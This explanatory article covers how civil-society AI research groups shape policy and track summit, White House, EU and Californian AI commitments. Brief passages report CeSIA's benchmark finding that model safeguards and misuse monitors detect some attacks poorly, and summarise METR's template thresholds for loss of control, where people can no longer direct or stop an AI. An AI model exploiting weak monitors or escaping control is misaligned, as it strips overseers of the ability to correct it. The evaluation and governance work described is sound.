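# How civil-society research organisations shape AI policy and scrutinise international AI commitments

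## What are these organisations, and which commitments do they scrutinise?

Civil-society research organisations are non-governmental, non-commercial bodies that produce research or analysis and use it to affect policy. The better-known ones working on artificial intelligence include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, AI Now in New York, METR in California, and SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris. Their staff write reports, test AI models, brief officials and comment on draft laws. Since 2023 many have also begun checking whether governments and AI companies keep their public promises about AI risk, and whether those promises were substantial.

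Governments and companies have made a series of AI commitments in quick succession, none of which is a law. The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The White House collected two sets of company commitments, in 2023 and 2026. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments, companies and a few non-profit bodies signed.

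### Who counts, and who does not

"Non-commercial" excludes the AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers and publish some of their work, but they sell the products those researchers examine and make the commitments being scrutinised. The term also excludes firms that test models for profit, even where their testing looks much like that of non-commercial organisations.

"Non-governmental" excludes the AI safety institutes, the state bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Non-governmental organisations can still work closely with state bodies. In its launch post, CeSIA described advising the French government on a national AI evaluation lab and reported close links with the LNE, the state metrology and testing laboratory that was to set it up. CeSIA could offer advice, but the LNE had the public mandate. A state institute will often see more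 than an outsider does, but it is badly placed to say publicly that a commitment its own government has signed is empty.

University groups are harder to separate from civil-society research organisations. Florian Martin-Bariteau directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa. When Canada signed the Paris Call, he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary standards had already failed and that nothing in the new text would work without regulators to follow it up. Any think tank could have made the same argument. But a university centre exists for teaching and scholarship, and its members choose when to enter policy debates, whereas a civil-society research organisation does research in order to change policy. The distinction is not strict, and it matters little when an academic does the same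 work.

A pure campaign starts from a demand and mobilises people behind it, mostly with other people's research. CeSIA is also near the border between campaigning and research. Its staff have campaigned by advising French YouTubers, one of whose videos passed three million views by CeSIA's count. They also published an op-ed, supported by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calling for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that nobody may permit whatever the benefit. CeSIA counts as a research organisation because it also produces work such as BELLS, its benchmark for the safeguards that surround a language model, such as monitoring software meant to catch users trying to trick the model into misbehaving. CeSIA's researchers found that every safeguard they tested did badly on at least one set of such attacks, with detection rates falling below 34.2%.

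### Five kinds of organisation

Policy institutes mainly analyse bills, compare regulatory models and propose wording. One example is the Ada Lovelace Institute, established in 2018 by the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust. It also studies what the public thinks of AI, so its submissions to government include evidence that legal analysis lacks.

Technical evaluators test AI models directly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for example, is a non-profit that gives AI systems tasks and measures how much the systems can do without human help. Testing by a body independent of the model's developer is called third-party evaluation, and several of the commitments below call for it.

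Company watchdogs monitor specific firms. The Midas Project, an American non-profit, compares what AI companies have promised with what they have published and done. Its staff maintain a public commitment tracker showing which signatories have delivered. This work takes patience and a good archive, but does not require a laboratory or privileged access.

Rights organisations approach AI through human rights law. Amnesty International asks whether a system discriminates, whether it exposes people to unlawful surveillance, and whether someone it harms can get a remedy. It focuses mostly on systems that police forces and welfare offices already use. A rights organisation can therefore criticise a summit declaration for neglecting people whom AI harms today, while a technical evaluator criticises the same declaration for neglecting dangerous capabilities that may arrive next year.

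CeSIA is a safety centre that also trains people and campaigns. It was founded in March 2024 and launched with eight employees, three freelancers and a larger number of volunteers. It does research and policy work, runs accredited university courses at two of France's *écoles normales supérieures*, is writing a textbook, and created ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety that has been repeated more than ten times in Europe and beyond. In its launch post, CeSIA says it works this broadly because technical solutions will stall if policymakers and the public do not understand the problem. The theory is that teaching finds recruits, research earns credibility with officials, and outreach changes what officials hear from everyone else. The launch post is CeSIA's description of itself, so it is weak evidence that the theory is right.

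These labels describe activities, and one organisation can have several. SaferAI grades AI companies on how they manage risk, which is watchdog work, but it has also signed the kind of text it assesses. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it as a signatory under "civil society", alongside LawZero (Bengio's non-profit), AI Safety Connect and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri.

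### The commitments

The seven texts below are the ones that these organisations have had most reason to examine.

- July 2023, White House company commitments: seven American AI companies made promises to the Biden administration, and others joined later. Voluntary.
- November 2023, Bletchley Declaration: governments only, with 28 signatories in the count of MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. A political declaration, not binding.
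- May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul: sixteen companies, whose names and promises are in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. Voluntary.
- February 2025, Paris AI Action Summit statement: 61 states, including China and India but not the United States or Britain, as the Czech news site reported in Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Not binding.
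- February 2026, New Delhi Declaration: governments at the Indian summit, in a text that, as MeriTalk quotes it, itself favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Not binding.
- 29 September 2026, White House Accord on Super Intelligence: President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Voluntary.
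- 9 November 2026, Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: governments, companies and civil-society bodies together. Not binding.

Who signed a commitment matters almost as much as its wording, since it covers only its signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four of the texts that companies could sign. Google and Meta signed at Seoul and at the White House, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that they had not signed the Paris Call, and neither had the American and Chinese governments. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the 2026 White House meeting without signing. The company joined the Paris Call six weeks later. Only five of the sixteen Seoul companies signed the Paris Call at its launch. No companies signed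 the February 2025 statement, and *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, from the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt, noted the absence of the technology industry's leaders.

Establishing who signed what can take some work. For the Paris Call, the Canadian page lists six states, ten companies and the four civil-society bodies, and adds that the list remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government put online the next morning, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil-society bodies. Neither page explains the differences. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where signatories want immediate results,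 but the Canadian version does not. This matters mainly to anyone who plans to check in a year whether the signatories verified anything, and they may want to save copies of the pages.

### Declarations, promises and laws

A summit declaration is a joint political text that governments issue, sometimes with companies, at or around an international meeting. By signing, a leader tells other governments what to expect. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Dutch government accurately labels the Paris Call a "diplomatic statement". A government that ignores a declaration faces embarrassment, mostly in front of the same counterparts at the next meeting.

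A company's voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. A company that breaks such a promise damages its reputation with customers, staff, journalists and officials only if somebody notices.

A law applies to companies whether or not they agreed to it, and it gives an authority the power to investigate and penalise them. The European Union's AI Act is the closest example. CeSIA contributed to the Act's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Developers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must still comply with the Act.

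The line between voluntary and binding commitments is not always clear. Signatories of the Paris Call commit themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This adds little in countries where such standards already have legal force, and in countries without any there may be nothing yet to comply with. Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it creates no new statutory obligation. However, its signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to codify the steps in legislation over time, so a voluntary text can serve as the basis for a binding one.

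There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary promises. Companies can adopt them faster than a legislature can pass a bill, and can revise them as the science changes. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to do so if they explained the changes publicly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the Accord as balancing regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues, who collected these reactions, also noted that companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had previously promised to. This makes it hard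 to say how much the Accord added.

### The missing enforcer

Unlike a law, these texts give nobody the job of checking compliance. The Accord provides for an independent external auditor at each company, but Business Standard notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, but when he announced the Accord, he did not name its members or explain how it would work, Hindustan Times reported. After the Paris Call, BetaKit could not say how anyone would enforce it.

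Outside organisations can partly fill that gap. Anyone can compare a promise with what the signatory has published since, and make the results public. But think tanks and watchdogs cannot demand internal documents or impose fines, so their findings affect a company's behaviour only if they reach people with some influence over it, such as customers, employees, investors or the officials who will write the next law.

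The companies decide much of what these organisations can compare. At Seoul they promised public transparency, except where this would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including civil society, take part in assessing their models. A company can keep that promise by explaining that outsiders take no part. The Seoul text in AGORA does contain one promise with a deadline that outsiders can check, which required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

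### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. It covers frontier AI, which the Seoul signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, a model that qualified in May 2024 may have fallen well below it by late 2026. A company whose models have all fallen behind could argue that its promises no longer apply to anything it sells.

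The core of a framework is its risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Under the Seoul text, companies can base thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, where the model will be used, or a mixture of these.

Suppose a developer's framework contains this rule: if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the company will not release it until safeguards reliably stop users from having it do so. The rule is more specific than a general pledge to act responsibly, because it names a capability and an action. But if the model gets in on two of twenty attempts in the company's test, the rule doesn't settle whether it has breached the threshold. One engineer could say that the model can break in, since it did, while another could say that a tool that fails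 nine times in ten is no threat. If the rule had specified "in more than one attempt out of twenty, on this set of networks", the model would have breached the threshold, and an outsider could confirm this from the published results. The Seoul signatories seem to have seen this problem, because their text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Even with a precise number, the developer still has discretion. The Seoul thresholds mark risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and the company itself assesses whether its mitigations are adequate and whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on. If no mitigation would be enough, the companies committed not to develop or deploy the model at all. In the invented case, the developer could report the two break-ins honestly, add a filter that blocks hacking requests, judge the filter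 good enough and release the model, all within its own framework. An outside body could check the break-in count from published results, but to check the filter it would have to test it, which requires the developer's permission if the model is unreleased.

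## How does a research organisation influence national AI policy?

An organisation that needs a developer's permission to test a model can still try to change the rules the developer works under. Governments make those rules in stages. Officials decide there is a problem, ask for views, draft a text, take it through a parliament and then explain to companies how to comply. Early on, an outside organisation can get a new idea onto the agenda but has little control over what officials do with it. Later, it can still change particular words, but other people have already settled the text's aims.

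### Answering consultations

In a consultation, officials publish questions and anyone can answer before a deadline. The organisation sends a written submission, and the officials usually publish a summary of what they heard before they draft anything. This route takes the fewest resources and is open to people who know nobody in government. *Our work*, a web page by the Canadian AI safety non-profit AIGS Canada, lists submissions on the federal voluntary code of conduct, the civil service's AI strategy, a fund for access to computing power, and the directive on automated decisions in government departments. Few of these subjects make the news, which is partly why a small organisation can hope to be noticed.

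In a public consultation in October 2025, the Canadian government gave people 30 days to answer 26 questions about AI, and received 64,600 responses. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, pointed out that officials relied heavily on AI to analyse them. They used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the responses and identify common themes, and said this cut many months of work to weeks.

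Software that looks for common themes is well suited to finding what thousands of people worry about. But a specialist's submission is useful mainly for what nobody else proposed, such as a definition or a threshold, and a summary of themes has no obvious place for that. The developers of all four models also had a commercial interest in the policy. The minister separately appointed a committee of 28 experts, and a specialist organisation would probably have gained more from a seat on it than from adding a submission to 64,600 others.

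### Testifying to parliaments

Parliamentary committees call witnesses when they examine a bill or investigate a subject. A witness makes a statement on the public record and answers questions. The committee can quote the answers in its report, and individual members can use them to draft amendments. Because the committee chooses whom to invite, an organisation normally needs a reputation first. AIGS Canada has given oral testimony as well as written submissions, and the written work may well have helped it get invited.

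An organisation can also influence a hearing without appearing at it, by giving members questions to ask, though it may have little time to do so. France's official AI commission, a group of experts the government had asked for a national strategy, delivered its report to the president on 13 March 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024), the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology questioned the commission's two co-chairs on 26 March. Anyone who wanted to brief the members beforehand had 13 days to read the report, find its weak points and get an appointment.

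A researcher can speak in parliament without testifying before a committee. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, lists two presentations at the French Senate on his CV, one to the minister for AI, but does not describe either as a committee hearing. Such a talk can persuade the people present, but it does not oblige anyone to reply or put the argument into a committee's report.

### Supplying legal text

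Most legislators have small staffs and few technical advisers, so an organisation that brings a usable clause saves them work. Supplying clauses works at the drafting and amendment stages, and it requires more precision than writing a report. "Developers should be open about serious incidents" is a reasonable recommendation, but nobody could enforce it. A clause must settle which developers it covers, what counts as serious, whom they must tell, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Whoever supplies the first version answers these questions, and later negotiators tend to argue about changes to that version.

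Outsiders can rarely prove that they wrote a clause, because officials do not usually credit the source of their wording. In California, however, an organisation can be the named sponsor of a bill. The sponsor proposes the bill or helps to develop it, and campaigns for it, while a legislator, called the "author", introduces it.

### Publishing templates

A template is a model document that a company or public body can copy and adapt. Templates are mainly useful once a rule exists or is close, when people have to work out how to document compliance. If a developer must publish a safety framework and has never written one, a free example with headings and specimen thresholds will influence the result, even if the company rewrites every line. The research organisation can have this influence without meeting anyone. However, a company can copy good language without changing how it tests its models,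 so its framework will look better than its practice.

### Writing a counter-report

An official government report influences which questions ministers and journalists discuss. Research organisations can try to change those questions with a counter-report, which covers the same subject with their own evidence and recommendations. They publish it after the official report but before the government has acted on it. In May 2024, for example, a bipartisan group of American senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. AI Now, Accountable Tech and other organisations responded the same month with a "shadow report", objecting that the senators had favoured spending on AI research over binding rules. A shadow report has no official standing, but sceptical legislators and reporters can cite it.

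The French commission was an obvious target for the same treatment. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. According to a summary by the Sorbonne's AI centre (SCAI), *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), their report made 25 recommendations for making France a major player in AI. The English edition is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: our ambition for France* (2024), and a safety researcher might well have wanted to respond to the title's emphasis on ambition.

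CeSIA does not claim to have produced a counter-report to the commission's report. Its launch post lists even a single blog post for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, but no counter-report, and there is none on Segerie's CV either. CeSIA was founded in the same month that the commission reported, so it was hardly in a position to produce one as an organisation.

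The think tank Institut Montaigne instead published its proposals, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, in January 2024, two months before the commission reported. A think tank that publishes while an official group is still writing can influence the recommendations rather than only dispute them afterwards, but it has to guess what the group will say.

### Organising coalitions

A coalition uses joint statements, events and campaigns to show officials that an idea has support beyond one organisation. This matters most when a government is deciding what to discuss and when legislators are about to vote. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, AI Now and other civil-society groups published a joint statement. They argued that companies must not assess themselves, that research used for policy should be independent of industry, and that there was already enough evidence of harm to justify mandatory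 transparency and testing. They also warned that the statement represented the views of only a few, because the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society.

A coalition generally has to agree on wording that every member accepts, which tends to remove the most specific demands. It can also lapse after the event it was formed for. AIGS Canada set up a Coalition for Responsible AI for the 2025 federal election and has since paused it to work on other projects. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, describes a more gradual approach. It began with the results of the consultation for the Paris summit, which had already identified concerns that organisations shared. It then held an official side event at the summit with the Future Society, Wikimedia France, the Avaaz Foundation and others, and surveyed civil-society organisations on AI governance.

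### France: the summit consultation and the evaluation institute

From September to December 2024, a coalition ran two open consultations, one for citizens and one for experts, to feed into the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, the coalition lists its members as the Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance), the civic-participation company Make.org, the French Digital Council, Sciences Po's technology hub and the AI and Society Institute. The citizen consultation asked a single question about how to make AI serve the public good and had 11,661 participants, according to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024). More than 200 experts and organisations contributed to the expert consultation, which the Future Society led, according to its own *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

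Leading a consultation gives an organisation more influence than answering one, because the organisers choose the questions, sort the answers and write the recommendations. Even one noun in a recommendation can matter. According to the coalition's announcement, participants wanted an "International Scientific Panel on AI Risks", but according to the Future Society's summary they wanted "International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks". A panel needs members, a budget and somebody to appoint it, whereas governments could describe almost any exchange between scientists as cooperation.

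The report's recommendations covered five priorities: global governance that includes civil society, shared standards for safe AI, education and work, the environment, and AI in the public interest. Under shared standards, the organisers recommended clear thresholds for oversight and an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card", a public assessment of whether companies had kept their promises from earlier summits.

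CeSIA says that the final report cited its contribution 11 times. This suggests that the report's drafters found the submission useful, but it doesn't show which recommendations CeSIA changed, if any, since a writer may cite a source for background or as one of a dozen that agree. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems without exposing private data, made a more specific claim. In *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*, it said that its submission "inspired" four of the deliverables, including the report card. OpenMined had proposed ways to check companies' commitments while protecting their sensitive information. With more than 200 contributors, several organisations could honestly believe that they were behind the same recommendation.

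The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also supported the thresholds. In its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, it asked governments to agree concrete steps towards compatible risk management, starting with international thresholds for advanced AI. It pointed out that other safety-critical industries already use such thresholds. CeSIA was working with the OECD on how to set quantitative ones.

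Bouverot, by then the president's special envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were calling for action, but she did not commit the government to any of the deliverables. In the statement that followed, published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories gave their priorities as advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides. They also took up energy use and the future of work, so some of the consultation's themes survived. But they only "noted" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, and adopted neither the report card nor the thresholds. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *France's AI Action Summit* that many civil-society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed with the declaration.

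CeSIA had more success with its other French request, for a national evaluation body, on which it was advising the government. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. INESIA brings together existing public bodies, including the LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer-science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry direct it.

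INESIA's creation is hard to credit to CeSIA, because Institut Montaigne had been asking for something similar since April 2023, almost a year before CeSIA existed. By January 2024 it was also pointing out that Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced institutes and that France was falling behind. It wanted an AI Authority that would rigorously evaluate the most advanced systems and help companies manage risk. As a first step, it proposed an evaluation centre, to open in 2024, that would bring together France's existing bodies. INESIA closely resembles that centre, though its creation still left France without an AI Authority. CeSIA may have influenced INESIA's design through its close links with the LNE, but the government had already heard the idea from a well-established think tank and seen three other countries adopt it.

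Segerie does not connect either Senate presentation with an amendment, a parliamentary question or a report. The presentations helped make CeSIA known to senators and the minister, but of the three French activities, they are the hardest to link to a result.

### The United Kingdom: a duty on regulators

The British case concerns a recommendation to place a statutory duty on regulators, which the government had already partly accepted. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers proposed to regulate AI through existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Each would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. There would be no new law at first, but ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators later to have "due regard" to the principles.

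A due-regard duty is fairly weak. A regulator has to consider the principles when it makes decisions and be able to show that it did, but it can still conclude that something else matters more. Without the duty, though, a regulator can legally ignore the principles.

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK*, which made 18 recommendations. One was to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the government's AI principles. The institute argued that regulators already have legal duties, and would have to put these ahead of any conflicting principle that had no legal force. It also asked for substantially more money for regulators and mandatory reporting by the developers of the largest models. In August 2023 the House of Commons science and technology committee called for a short AI bill and asked ministers whether it would include the due-regard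 duty.

The government replied to its consultation in February 2024 and did not introduce the duty. It argued that an approach without legislation was easier to adapt while regulators were still learning, and said it would keep the question under review. Instead of legislating, it asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and announced £10 million to help regulators build their expertise.

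The institute asked for a legal duty on regulators, but the government only sent them a request with a deadline. This was still useful, because the regulators' published plans let outsiders see which of them had thought seriously about AI. But a later government could drop the arrangement without asking Parliament. The government lost office in July 2024, and its successor's first legislative programme referred instead to requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, which was closer to the institute's reporting proposal than to the duty on regulators.

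The institute chose its target sensibly. It asked ministers to do something they had said they expected to do, it had the support of a parliamentary committee, and the measure would have cost little. The proposal still failed because the government did not want to legislate yet.

### The European Union: the Code of Practice and METR's template

Independent experts wrote three drafts of the AI Act's Code of Practice between November 2024 and March 2025, invited comments on each, and published the final version in July 2025. Close to a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society bodies took part. The process gave outside organisations an unusually good chance to influence the text, because they could read a draft, propose a change and check whether the next draft included it.

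CeSIA contributed to all three rounds, and its claims about what it achieved have become stronger over time. In its launch post, published during drafting, it said it was contributing. In a 2026 recruitment post, it said its contributions "have been incorporated" into the Code. Segerie says on his CV that the final draft included recommendations "verbatim".

The last of these is the easiest to check. Somebody would need to find the sentence from CeSIA's submission in the next draft, confirm that it was missing from the previous one, and make sure that no other contributor had submitted the same words. CeSIA does not identify the passages in either document, so its claim is unverified. Even if it is right, the importance of the change depends on the sentence, because a developer would hardly notice some changes of wording but would have to delay a release because of others.

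Others wanted much the same thing. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported CeSIA's op-ed on red lines, chaired the working group on technical measures against risk. CFG and many of the organisations in the French consultation had called for agreed thresholds. When some of the people drafting a text already support an organisation's ideas, the organisation will find it easier to get its sentences accepted, but harder to show that the text would have been different without it.

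METR used the same Code to write a template, published in French as *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, which is a complete safety framework for an imaginary frontier developer. METR based it mainly on the safety section of the Code's third draft, and secondarily on the common features of frameworks that companies had already published. It released the template in English, French and Chinese and put it in the public domain, so companies can copy it without permission or credit. METR warns that it has not checked the template for legal compliance with the Code, and that the template does not represent its view of an ideal framework.

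The template covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The sections on specific risks start from an unacceptable level and give a reason for it. They then describe how harm could come about, name some tests, and set out safeguards along with their limitations. These are some of the specimen thresholds:

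- For cyberattacks, a model reaches the unacceptable level if it can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations, at no greater cost than hiring human experts.
- For chemical and biological weapons, the level is expert guidance that considerably raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
- For automated AI research, which the template treats as part of loss of control, the model would have to roughly double the rate at which effective computing power grows, or replace junior machine-learning researchers at a fraction of their cost.

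The template also lists actions the company must take at these levels. Before developing a model that reaches the cyberattack threshold, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to SL3, a level on the research organisation RAND's security scale that would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Before releasing the model, the company must verify the identity of anyone who uses its advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for misuse. A model that reaches the threshold for automated research requires at least SL4, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading states.

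METR left gaps in square brackets for further tests and safeguards, and developers may change the thresholds, because the Code does not prescribe them. METR notes beside the suggested tests that scores on them do not clearly correspond to the ability to cause real harm. This is the same difficulty as with the two break-ins out of twenty. A company could adopt the cyberattack threshold word for word and still have wide discretion in deciding whether its model had reached a state's level of sophistication.

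The final Code covers the same four risks as the template, but this is not evidence of METR's influence, because METR took them from the third draft. The difference in security requirements is more informative. Under the final Code, a company sets its own security goal and states which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and attackers without state backing. The requirement is fairly close to SL3 in substance, but the company no longer has to meet an outside organisation's standard.

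METR's template includes independent evaluations before and after a model's release. The final Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. A developer that copied METR's text would therefore promise slightly more than the Code requires. This is one advantage to a safety organisation of basing a template on a draft, although a company's lawyers would probably notice the difference.

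CeSIA also tried to protect existing European rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. It wanted to postpone the duties on high-risk systems in areas such as policing, justice and elections from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on regulated products such as aircraft and industrial machinery to August 2028. It also proposed that providers who judged their systems exempt from the high-risk category should no longer have to record this in a public database.

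CeSIA opposed both changes in its newsletter *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*. The Commission had justified the delay on the grounds that the technical standards were late. CeSIA replied that Article 41 of the Act already allowed the Commission to issue provisional specifications in that situation. This was a good legal point, but it did not prevent the delay. The National Law Review, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), reported that the high-risk duties would now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, as the Commission had proposed. A coalition of AI providers had wanted the delay, and others besides CeSIA had opposed it.

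### The United States: California's SB 53

American non-profits have had more success in the states than in Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and three non-profits sponsored it: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. All three do more advocacy than research.

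In 2024 Encode and Economic Security California Action, together with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener introduced. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics to study the problem. In June 2025 they recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party assessments.

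The sponsors then supported a bill that stayed close to these recommendations. As amended in July 2025, SB 53 would have required large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year. The final version requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The final version also keeps the whistleblower protections.

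Much of this resembles what companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul, but the state can now fine them for ignoring their own frameworks. Anthropic, which had already published a framework, endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. The governor's experts had recommended most of the same measures, which must have made the bill easier for him to sign than its predecessor. The sponsors still had to turn those recommendations into clauses and keep them in the bill for about three months until it became law.

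Supporters of mandatory audits did not get them in the final law. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not have to use any.

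## What access do they have to officials, and how independent are they?

The sponsors of a Californian bill have a recognised part in writing it. No outside organisation has that standing at an international AI summit, where the host government decides who comes, what they discuss and who sees the draft declaration. Hosts usually say that civil society took part, which can mean any of four things:

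- Being consulted: officials ask for views, usually in writing, and decide by themselves what to do with them.
- Speaking at a side event: the organisation gets an audience in the same city and the same week, and some officials may come.
- Sitting in the room: its representative hears the ministers and chief executives and can object to what they say, although governments may already have settled the text.
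- Helping to set the agenda or draft the text: the organisation can put a subject on the programme, or change a sentence before governments agree to it.

The order is only a rough guide to how useful each kind of access is. A researcher who spends an hour with three sympathetic officials at a side event may achieve more than one who speaks to thirty ministers for two minutes.

### Bletchley and Seoul

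In October 2023 Matt Clifford, who helped lead preparations for Bletchley, announced that about 100 people would attend. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, quoted him as saying they would be "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier developers, academics and international civil society. An even split would have given civil society about 25 places.

Civil society probably had fewer places at the 2023 AI Safety Summit than the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), suggests. The list puts academia and civil society under one heading, which includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, but also a British state research funder, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models. According to the AI Now Institute, its executive director,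 Amba Kak, was one of three civil-society representatives at the "summit table". Either most of the listed bodies were not at the table at the time, or the figure refers to one of the smaller sessions. Kak praised the commitments to test models before deployment, but warned that a handful of private companies could become still more dominant.

Organisations without an invitation could contribute to the engagement exercise that officials ran before the summit. In its summary, also headed *AI Safety Summit*, the government said that these views had "helped shape the conversation on AI safety". Nobody can really check this claim, because there is no text of that conversation to compare with the submissions.

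Secrecy made it harder for uninvited organisations to prepare for the summit. On 23 October, nine days before it opened, Byline Times complained in *Outside the system* (2023) that the public still had no attendee list, exact agenda or expected outcomes. The programme summary had come out only the week before. The UK government had added the attendee list to its summit pages by 31 October, the day before the opening. By then, uninvited organisations had no time to find out which invited ones might raise their concerns.

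Attendance at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was also by selection. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* described the participants as governments and "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society.

### Paris, February 2025

The French organisers gave civil society a more formal role. They set up working groups and a steering committee that included people from outside government, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Together with the consultation that the Future Society led, this is the closest civil society has come to setting a summit's agenda. But Hickok and colleagues found that the groups' impact varied and that the organisers restricted access to the main summit.

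Specialists in frontier risk did badly at the Paris AI summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who was there, described their experience in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment started at the Bletchley summit, was discussed in a back room. He was plainly disappointed and wrote that he and many others had misjudged how far political priorities had moved.

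The hotel events still had some value. According to Segerie, CeSIA co-organised a safety symposium with keynotes by Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and hosted an official side event with METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the United Nations. A second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, says the side events showed real progress in research on risk management, while political momentum faded in the main hall.

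Governments decided what went into the declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a Times report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If the report is right, one government's conditions had more influence on the negotiation than the whole public consultation, although the organisers kept energy use in the final declaration.

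### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was open to far more people. The government set up working groups and published their results, created expert engagement groups, and accredited events run by outside organisations before the summit. Civil-society sessions were on the main programme, and the general public could attend. Hickok and colleagues, who ran one of the side events, say it brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Segerie says CeSIA held a workshop on red lines there with officials from the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO.

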